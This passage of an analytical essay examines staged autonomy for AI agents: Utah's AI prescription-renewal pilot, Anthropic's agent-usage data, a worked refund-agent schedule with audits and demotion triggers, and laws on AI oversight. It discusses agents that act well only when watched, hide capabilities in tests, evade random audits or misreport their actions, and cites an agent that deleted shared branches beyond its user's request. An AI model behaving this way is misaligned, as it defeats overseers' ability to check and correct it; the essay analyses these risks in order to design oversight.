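The 91 per cent figure is fairer than the higher one, which counts renewals where, in the state's words, "at least one of two physicians agreed" (Marginal Revolution, *Doc in a Box*, 2026). Second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first doctor had objected to, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also checked the 164 accepted renewals and questioned 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83 per cent of the 180.

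Neither figure measures how often the system was right. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor might not have known anything was missing. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that many of the disagreements were ordinary differences of opinion, but two doctors reading the same incomplete history can also make the same mistake.

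Severity matters more than the number of disagreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

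Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of the escalations and considered the rest overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but if the company does it just before phase two, the results from phase one will come from a more cautious version of the system than the one given more autonomy.

### What 250 patients can show

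If the system makes no errors across all 250 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on its error rate. But the system would have sent only about 180 of those prescriptions to a pharmacy by itself, and counting only those raises the bound to about 1.7 per cent. At that rate, about 12 of the roughly 720 renewals in phase two could be wrong.

There is much less evidence about any particular drug. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, there is on average little more than one patient per drug. If one patient in 200 takes flecainide, there is a 29 per cent chance that none of the 250 does.

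Phase one is good at finding common faults. If the system misread one label in 20, doctors would almost certainly see several misreadings. But phase one is a poor test for rare, serious errors, which matter most with blood thinners. The rule that Medical Economics and Dinsmore reported would have been better than the real one, because it would have required 250 reviewed renewals for blood thinners alone. Utah could also have moved low-risk drugs to phase two first.

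In phase three, reviewers would be slow to find rare errors. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and one is seriously wrong, a 5 per cent sample has a one in 20 chance of including it. Reviewers would take 20 months on average to find the first such error, even if they recognised it as soon as they saw it. Until then the state would depend on complaints and on pharmacists, who can refer any AI-generated renewal to a doctor.

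The agreement also lacks a more basic part of staged autonomy, a pass mark for each phase. It names what to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but officials have to decide whether 91 per cent is enough after seeing the result. The agreement has no rule for returning to an earlier phase, although the state can change the safety protocol or end the agreement at any time.

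### The medical board's call for a halt

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the state had told them about the pilot only after it went live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and interactions and adjust the dose. Patients who keep refilling without this review, they wrote, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

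The state refused the next day. It answered in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that patients still had to see a doctor at regular intervals.

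The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, since a suspension would have stopped the collection of evidence while doctors were still checking everything. But the reply barely addresses whether phase two would be safe, and the board's objections are stronger once doctors review a renewal only after the patient has it. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

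The state did narrow the pilot in smaller ways. According to its slides, it removed one drug from the list, tightened the requirements on health records and started an independent evaluation. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had examined whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing records. Removing a single drug is a good example of how to narrow autonomy because it addresses a specific risk and leaves the rest of the pilot running.

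About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state and the board had set up a joint working group. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and it could be extended once, on request, by up to 12 months. That month the state also announced more health pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

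ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after the system issues them to the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Those 100 cases may be better evidence than 250 more varied ones. The system can only choose from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne, so the state can learn more from each case about the next one.

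On 24 November Utah's AI office posted a draft law for 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Doctronic's phase one can meet that definition, but phases two and three can't because any review happens after the output has reached the patient.

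### How users widen autonomy without a plan

Most people who give an agent more autonomy do so without set phases or pass marks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

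That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Claude Code also required approvals by default at the time, so some people may just have taken a while to change the setting. Users who had a bad experience early on may have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. Also, not every interruption prevented a mistake. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

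Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops and asked for approval for an action in 11 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but accepts that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

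Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 individual actions by customers' agents. Claude judged 0.8 per cent of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The percentage may make irreversible actions look rarer than they are, because a programming agent that edits 300 files counts 300 times and an agent that makes one bank transfer counts once. Some of the actions were probably simulated, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed an agent's work later.

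### Whether agents could handle more

Anthropic claims that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One piece of evidence is that the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone would probably have caused a jump at each release. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

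This is decent evidence that programmers could often have let the agent carry on, but much weaker evidence that they should have. The study measures how long agents work and how often they succeed, but not how much harm their failures cause. Anthropic also compares its longest turns with METR's 50 per cent time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though it acknowledges the two are not directly comparable.

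Anthropic, which sells these agents, recommends that governments not require a person to approve every action. The study supports this for programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. But Anthropic also points out that checking an agent's work in medicine or law may take as much expertise as doing it. Utah's phase one requires this kind of approval, which is probably right for a new system that renews blood thinners.

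### What people say they want to delegate

Usage data can't show which tasks people would like to keep for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks that an agent might do for them. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and physical health.

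People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for that task. The link with earlier use fits Anthropic's finding that autonomy grows with experience, but it could also arise because people who like delegating a task start sooner. Privacy worries made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for other factors.

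Many respondents were happy for an agent to do most of a task as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say. Experienced users in Anthropic's study behaved similarly, although they were mostly programmers and the survey covered imagined situations. The survey averaged about 58 answers per task, so it is a better guide to broad areas than to single tasks.

People who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. An agent's good record wouldn't remove that concern. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday has no reason to hand the planning over just because the agent has booked 1,000 flights correctly. Evidence can show that widening an agent's autonomy would be safe, but the person still has to want the agent to have more autonomy.

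### Whether a good record carries over

Support for staged autonomy goes beyond Utah. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its ten principles for managing agents include validation before deployment, assurance while the agent is running, the ability to interrupt it, and human oversight. An agent that passes its first test would still face checks afterwards. For AI's effects on mental health, the paper recommends real-world trials with "cautious, graduated rollout", as in clinical trials.

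Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, applies a similar idea to AI systems in general. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. It treats granting them irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. Staged autonomy depends on this distinction, because nobody can return an agent with irrevocable power to an earlier stage.

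A good record on small tasks is weak evidence of reliability on large ones. The refund agent might handle 5,000 refunds under $50 perfectly and still be unreliable at $900, where disputes are more complicated and fraudsters try harder, so its small refunds alone don't justify promoting it. The shop can get better evidence by repeating its trial on real requests for large refunds before the agent can pay any. But the trial can't show how customers will behave once they learn that a machine pays $900 without a person checking.

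The agent may also behave well only while someone is watching. Bengio and colleagues want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its capabilities or aims. Close review in an early stage has the same weakness as a test, because the agent may realize that someone is checking everything.

Random audits partly solve this problem. If the agent can't tell which refunds an employee will check later, it can't behave better on those than on the rest, so the audited refunds are a fair sample. The shop should therefore keep auditing after every promotion and avoid telling the agent which refunds it will audit. But if the shop audited 5 per cent of refunds, an agent that cheated once a year would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping the audit. No affordable amount of auditing would reliably catch it, so the shop has to be able to bear the worst thing the agent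 could do at each stage. A payment limit enforced outside the agent applies even to refunds that nobody checks.

### A schedule for the refund agent

The shop's schedule could have four stages. It is based on the assumption that 93 per cent of the 18,000 yearly requests are for less than $200, 5 per cent for $200 to $500, and 2 per cent for more. A mistake here is a payment the customer wasn't owed.

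| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks | Evidence for the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recommend refunds | An employee decides every request | 1,000 requests with at most four mistakes, and 200 invented fraud attempts with none successful |
| 2 | Pay up to $200 | An employee checks every payment before it leaves the next morning | 1,000 payments with at most two mistakes found |
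| 3 | Pay up to $200 | An automated reviewer checks every payment, and an employee audits a random 5% | 750 proposed refunds of $200–$500 without a mistake |
| 4 | Pay up to $500 | As in stage 3, with a 20% audit above $200 | None |

At every stage, an employee decides any refund above the agent's limit, and the agent records what it would have done. Each promotion changes either what the agent may pay or how closely people check it, so if mistakes increase, the manager can probably tell why.

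Four mistakes in 1,000 requests put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.9 per cent. The limit on mistakes found is lower in stage 2 because a tired employee will miss some. If the employee catches 70 per cent of mistakes in the planted-error test, finding two in 1,000 requests gives roughly the same bound. At about 49 requests a day, the first two stages would take around three weeks each.

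The third takes much longer. A prompt costs $2, so a reviewer who catches every mistake is worth paying for on a $500 refund unless the agent's error rate is below 0.4 per cent. Showing that takes about 750 clean cases, which would take ten months because the shop gets only 900 requests of that size a year. For $1,000 refunds, the agent would need 1,500 clean cases, which would take more than four years, and the shop will probably have replaced the model by then. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, the agent would need half as many clean cases at each size. Either way, the largest refunds should stay with an employee, which costs little because there is only about one a day.

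The shop also writes down what narrows the agent's autonomy:

| Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The agent tries to get round a limit or gives a false account of what it did | It stops immediately, and returns to stage 1 after an investigation |
| An employee finds two or more mistakes in a month's random audit | It returns to stage 2 |
| The shop wants to use a new model or give the agent a new tool | The new version starts at stage 1 while the old one keeps working |
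| The employee fails the planted-error test | The agent can't be promoted, and a colleague takes over the checks |
| The first December in stage 3 or 4 begins | It returns to stage 2 until January, because its record doesn't cover the Christmas rush |
| Twelve months pass | The permission expires unless the manager renews it |

One false report is enough for the first trigger because the rest of the evidence depends on the agent's honesty. A single wrong payment isn't enough, since even a good agent sometimes makes one.

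In stage 3, the monthly audit covers about 70 refunds, and finding two or more mistakes triggers a demotion. If the agent's error rate is 0.5 per cent, there is about a 5 per cent chance of this each month, so a false alarm would occur roughly every 20 months. If the rate jumped to 5 per cent, the audit would have about an 87 per cent chance of triggering a demotion that month. If it rose to 2 per cent, the chance would be only 41 per cent each month, and the rise could easily go unnoticed for two or three months.

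An agent should move down a stage automatically but move up only with the manager's signature. Returning to stage 2 means checking about 46 payments a day, so an unnecessary month there costs roughly $1,150 in wages. But a faulty agent left at stage 3 could pay out $5,000 in a day before reaching its cap.

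## Why public debate and law have dwelt on accuracy, hallucination and bias

Public arguments about AI are rarely as specific as the refund agent's schedule. Much of the law has focused on whether AI's answers are true and fair, and has neglected how far AI systems may act without a person. Public opinion fits that description less well, because people also worry about jobs and human control, and few mention hallucination, meaning false content that an AI system presents as fact.

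### What surveys show

Pollsters often give people a list of concerns, so the answers depend on what the list contains. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. Sixty-six per cent were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 57 per cent about weaker connections between people, 56 per cent about job losses and 55 per cent about biased decisions. The report also discusses concerns such as impersonation and the misuse of personal data, but none about AI acting without a person's approval, so these answers can't show whether people worried more about bias than about autonomy.

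Pew also asked about control in the survey, and 55 per cent wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives. But someone could give that answer about an unwanted chatbot on a bank's website as easily as about an agent with access to their account.

In September 2026, the AP-NORC research centre asked 2,140 adults what the American government should prioritise in its approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten chose keeping AI under human control as a priority, with similar support among Democrats and Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also gives results for protecting workers, limiting environmental harm, growing the economy, promoting innovation and competing with China. Neither account mentions accuracy or bias, whereas Pew's list left out autonomy.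 It would be a mistake to infer from these omissions that Americans had stopped caring about biased AI or had no worries about autonomy.

An open-ended question avoids this problem. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 people why they rated AI's risks to society as high. They gave their main reason in their own words, and Pew grouped the answers. Some people gave more than one reason.

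| Reason for rating the risks as high | Share |
| --- | --- |
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| AI makes information less accurate | 18% |
| People may lose control of AI | 17% |
| People will use AI for scams, hacking and other bad purposes | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Inequality | 2% |

The difference between 18 and 17 per cent is well within sampling error, so accuracy and control effectively tied. Most answers about accuracy concerned fakes and misinformation. Only 3 per cent of people mentioned AI's own mistakes, including hallucinations, and Pew had no separate category for bias.

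The 17 per cent combines people who feared that AI would take over (9 per cent) with people who thought nobody controlled it (8 per cent), so it doesn't measure concern about agents either. One man quoted in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) expected society to be too slow to regulate AI. His worry is about legislation and has little to do with whether an assistant should ask before it sends an email.

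The most direct evidence on autonomy is Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About a third would let it assist with hiring if a person made the decision. The sample came from an online panel and was not random, so the exact figures are less reliable than Pew's, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a one-sided result. In all five cases, an institution makes a decision about someone. People may be more relaxed about an agent that books their own travel, as Wheeler and colleagues found.

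Job loss is at least as prominent as any of these concerns. Gallup found in 2026 that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at seven in ten. In open-ended answers to Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss was a top concern and misinformation was the second major theme. Privacy is also a concern, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that most people expected AI to put their personal information at risk.

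### Guidelines and newspapers

People who wrote about AI ethics professionally put fairness ahead of control. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, but freedom or autonomy in only 34. Even 34 overstates the attention to autonomous machines, because the autonomy discussed was mostly people's, such as their freedom to make their own choices.

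*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) examined 36 prominent documents on AI principles. All 36 included fairness and non-discrimination, while 69 per cent included human control of technology. The study placed accuracy under professional responsibility rather than treating it as a separate theme. Both studies count a principle as present regardless of how much space a document gives it, and both predate ChatGPT.

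*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) analysed 30 years of New York Times articles and found that worries about losing control of AI had grown in the preceding years, along with worries about ethics and work. This evidence is limited to one newspaper before the arrival of chatbots, but it suggests that journalists' interest in the subject is not new.

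In most of these surveys and studies, "control" means humanity's control over AI in general. Few cover which actions an agent may take alone, a decision that a shop or a hospital has to make.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Most of them fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Three articles cover bias, accuracy and human oversight:

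| Article | What the provider must do | What the article leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, data | Examine the training and test data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them | How large a remaining disparity is acceptable |
| 15, accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and declare the level and the measure in the instructions | What level is appropriate |
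| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Which actions need approval, and how many errors the overseer must catch |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers have to state how accurate their systems are, but nobody has to state how often the overseer catches a mistake. A company could advertise 99 per cent accuracy and appoint a reviewer who stops only one wrong action in seven. A regulator might object that this oversight is ineffective, but the Act doesn't provide the figure needed to prove it.

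Article 14 also affects the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications and reject candidates. It has to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 expects that person to be able to:

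- understand what the agent can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the agent's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its decisions
- stop it safely.

The company must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the agent if it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights.

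None of this requires a recruiter to approve each rejection. If monitoring and a stop button suit the risk, the company may let the agent reject people by itself. The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For these, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for, and much less on what it can do. Customer refunds are not on the list, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the shop's agent even if the shop removed the daily cap and gave it access to the company's whole bank account. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if its only tool is a spreadsheet.

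Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The delay covers all three articles, so it doesn't favour accuracy over oversight.

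### Decisions without a person

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, deals with autonomy more directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

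European lawmakers limited what machines could decide alone long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and decades before anyone wrote guidelines on AI bias. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing judgments of human behaviour on automated processing, and a European directive of 1995 contained an early version of the GDPR's Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A company therefore can't be sure of escaping Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so the current text may be different.

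Article 22 is still a poor guide to most of what agents do. It protects the person a decision is about. A rejected job applicant could invoke it, but a customer who doesn't get a $40 refund probably couldn't, because the effect is too small. It doesn't help an engineer whose agent deletes a colleague's work, since deleting a file isn't a decision about a person.

### Discrimination law in Illinois and Colorado

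American states have approached AI mainly as a discrimination problem. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers also may not use postcodes as a proxy for these groups, and they must tell workers when they use AI for these purposes.

The Illinois rule applies whether software rejects applicants by itself or a recruiter approves every rejection. That makes sense for discrimination, because the applicant loses the job either way. But an employer could let an agent reject 10,000 people without anyone looking at an application and still comply with the rule, as long as the employer had given notice and the results didn't discriminate.

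The AI law Colorado passed in 2024 came closer to limiting autonomy. As first enacted, it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. It also let people appeal against an unfavourable decision, with human review if technically feasible. Because an appeal comes after the decision, it would have made mistakes easier to correct but would not have prevented them. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, so companies in Colorado need to check the version now in force.

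### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Unlike the laws above, it starts with what an agent can do. Organisations should consider whether an agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They should then limit its tools and access before deployment.

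The framework also recommends gradual rollout, continued monitoring, and checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as before an irreversible step. It warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check that their human oversight works. The owner of the refund agent would recognise nearly all of this advice.

The framework addresses the right decisions, which the EU's rules don't, but unlike those rules it is voluntary. It also doesn't set numbers, so a shop that followed it would still have to work out for itself that $200 is a sensible limit and that 60 planted errors are enough for a test.

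### Why accuracy and bias came first

Timing probably explains much of the attention to hallucination. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by August 2024 a third of American adults had used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center. A chatbot typically fails by giving a false answer. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI executive's prediction that 2025 would be the year of AI agents. The AI Act was already law by then. Singapore's officials wrote their framework after agents were on the market, which made it much easier to be specific.

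All 36 of Fjeld and colleagues' documents covered bias before most people had used a chatbot, so timing can't explain the attention to it. Bias drew attention partly because researchers could demonstrate it with a table of numbers. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed this way of measuring fairness, but anyone could repeat the calculation. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that identified gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned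 men.

A figure like that is harder to produce for an agent that oversteps, because an investigator needs a log of what the agent did and a record of what its user had authorised, and companies rarely publish either. But this explanation rests on a few famous cases, and their subjects mattered too. People would have cared about unfair prison sentences even if the numbers had been hard to get.

Regulators offered a legal explanation. In April 2023, four American agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said in a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems as well as other practices. They could act against a biased hiring tool without waiting for a new law. Courts could also apply existing law to false answers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal treated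 the case as ordinary negligent misrepresentation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The law also has rules that could apply to AI agents, such as those on when an employer is liable for what an employee does. Chai and Railton add that the law already regulates corporations, which are a kind of artificial agent, without assuming that they have minds. But these rules can be hard to apply to AI agents. Soder and colleagues point out that the harm may be hard to prove, that several companies may have contributed to it, and that it may be unclear whether anyone could have prevented it. A false statement on an airline's own website raises few of these difficulties.

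For researchers, benchmarks may have been more important. Feng and colleagues suggest that work on agents still focuses on automating tasks partly because the usual benchmarks measure little except how accurately an agent completes a task by itself. An agent that sensibly stops to ask a question earns no extra credit on such a test and may be marked as failing. This explains well what developers optimise, but benchmarks probably had little influence on voters or journalists.

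### The association with distant risks

Autonomy may also have seemed like a subject for people who worried about human extinction. Companies encouraged this association by treating autonomy as a property of dangerous models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Feng and colleagues describe it, classed systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing significantly higher risk. This classification describes how powerful a model is, which doesn't help a customer decide whether an agent should ask before it pays a bill.

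Researchers who studied bias had reason to be suspicious of warnings about losing control of AI. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, partly because of the risk of losing control of civilisation. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing. The division was never complete, however, since Margaret Mitchell signed that reply and two years later was the lead author of the paper that opposes fully autonomous agents.

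The reply reflects a common fear that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

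The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. People worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks.

The experiments don't settle the matter for governments. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after people read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. They didn't test the reverse possibility, that attention to bias and false answers has reduced concern about autonomy, though there is little reason to expect this if concern isn't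 a fixed quantity.

Of these explanations, timing is the best supported for the focus on hallucination, and the combination of clear numbers and existing law is the best supported for the focus on bias. The association with distant risks is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes mostly from how people argued in 2023.

### The case for concentrating on accuracy and bias

Lawmakers may also have concentrated on accuracy and bias because these problems were causing most of the visible harm. From 2013 to 2015, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in benefit claims. The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the software had found fraud without any human involvement, and about 93 per cent of the findings were wrong. By then, the agency had demanded repayments with heavy penalties and taken money from people's wages and tax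 refunds.

MiDAS was a failure of accuracy, but autonomy made it far worse. If the same software had only flagged claims for an investigator, many of the false accusations might have ended on the investigator's desk. The two problems multiply each other. Over N actions a year, with an error rate q, a catch rate r and a loss L per error:

yearly loss = N × q × (1 − r) × L

The shop loses about $9,300 a year if it handles 18,000 requests with a 1 per cent error rate, a typical refund of $60 and a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of errors. It could halve that loss by reducing the error rate to 0.5 per cent or by finding a reviewer who catches 57 per cent of errors. Improving accuracy may well be cheaper, and accuracy doesn't decline over a shift as a reviewer's attention does. Given how often human oversight fails, a regulator could reasonably decide to push for better systems first.

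Bias also needs rules of its own, because approving actions one at a time can't reveal it. Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 valid requests from each of two districts, and wrongly refuses 50 from one and 100 from the other. An employee who reviews the refusals one by one sees 150 ordinary mistakes, and would have to count them by district to find that customers in one are twice as likely to be denied money they are owed. COMPAS had no autonomy in the relevant sense, since judges made the decisions, but its scores could still influence how long someone spent in prison.

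The argument does not cover every failure. Anthropic's agent that deleted shared branches carried out the deletion competently, but went beyond what its user had asked. It had not stated anything false or treated any group unfairly. Neither better accuracy on programming tasks nor more balanced training data would have prevented the deletion.

### What lawmakers did about cars

Lawmakers addressed autonomy early for machines that could obviously kill people, such as weapons and cars. Soder and colleagues take the British approach to cars as a model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives in self-driving mode. Responsibility moves to the company behind the technology. A 2018 law also protects users from civil claims.

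A similar proposal for AI agents uses five levels of autonomy. The user would remain mostly liable at levels 1 and 2, where they supervise the agent closely. Responsibility would start to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers and providers would bear more of it at level 5. The proposal also includes compulsory logs and insurance that pays victims quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

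Liability should follow control, but users have more control over an agent's autonomy than drivers have over a car's. The user of a programming agent can switch off every permission prompt with one setting, while a driver can't give a car more autonomy than its manufacturer built and the government authorised. If the developer then became liable because the user had little control, careless users would shift liability for their own choice to the developer. A court would do better to ask who chose the level of autonomy, and whether the developer made a dangerous choice too easy. Anthropic, for example, had a larger part in choosing the level once it made auto mode the default than when users had to turn the mode on themselves.

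### How attention moved in 2026

By autumn 2026, control over AI had become an ordinary political subject. Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk that powerful models might evade human control, once confined to science fiction, had become a more pressing concern. They also report that leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Chai and Railton give the example of a White House intervention earlier that year, when access to two of Anthropic's models was temporarily blocked.

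Most of the new American proposals are about how powerful models may become. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Such a ban would not help a shop with an ordinary model decide whether to let its agent pay refunds. Reason thinks the bill's definition would also cover models people already use, the same difficulty Mitchell and colleagues had in defining full autonomy.

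The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, mainly covers how developers manage themselves. (Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could restrict what the companies' own agents may do during research, as OpenAI's rules now do. The commitments are voluntary and don't cover the businesses that buy agents.

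The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December, comes closest to addressing the decisions made in a business like the shop, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would also address models' power by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

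| Measure | Status | What it mainly governs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | A model's power |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | How developers manage risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A model's power, and who pays for some of its actions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Oversight of high-risk uses |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Significant decisions about people without human involvement |
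| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | An agent's permissions |

Liability would change an agent's permissions indirectly. A shop that counts only its own losses never has the agent ask before closing a private customer's account, although a mistake costs the customer $400. If the developer had to compensate the customer, a 1 per cent error rate would cost the developer an average of $4 per closure, so it would have good reason to make the agent ask by default, or to leave out the account-closing tool unless a shop requested it.

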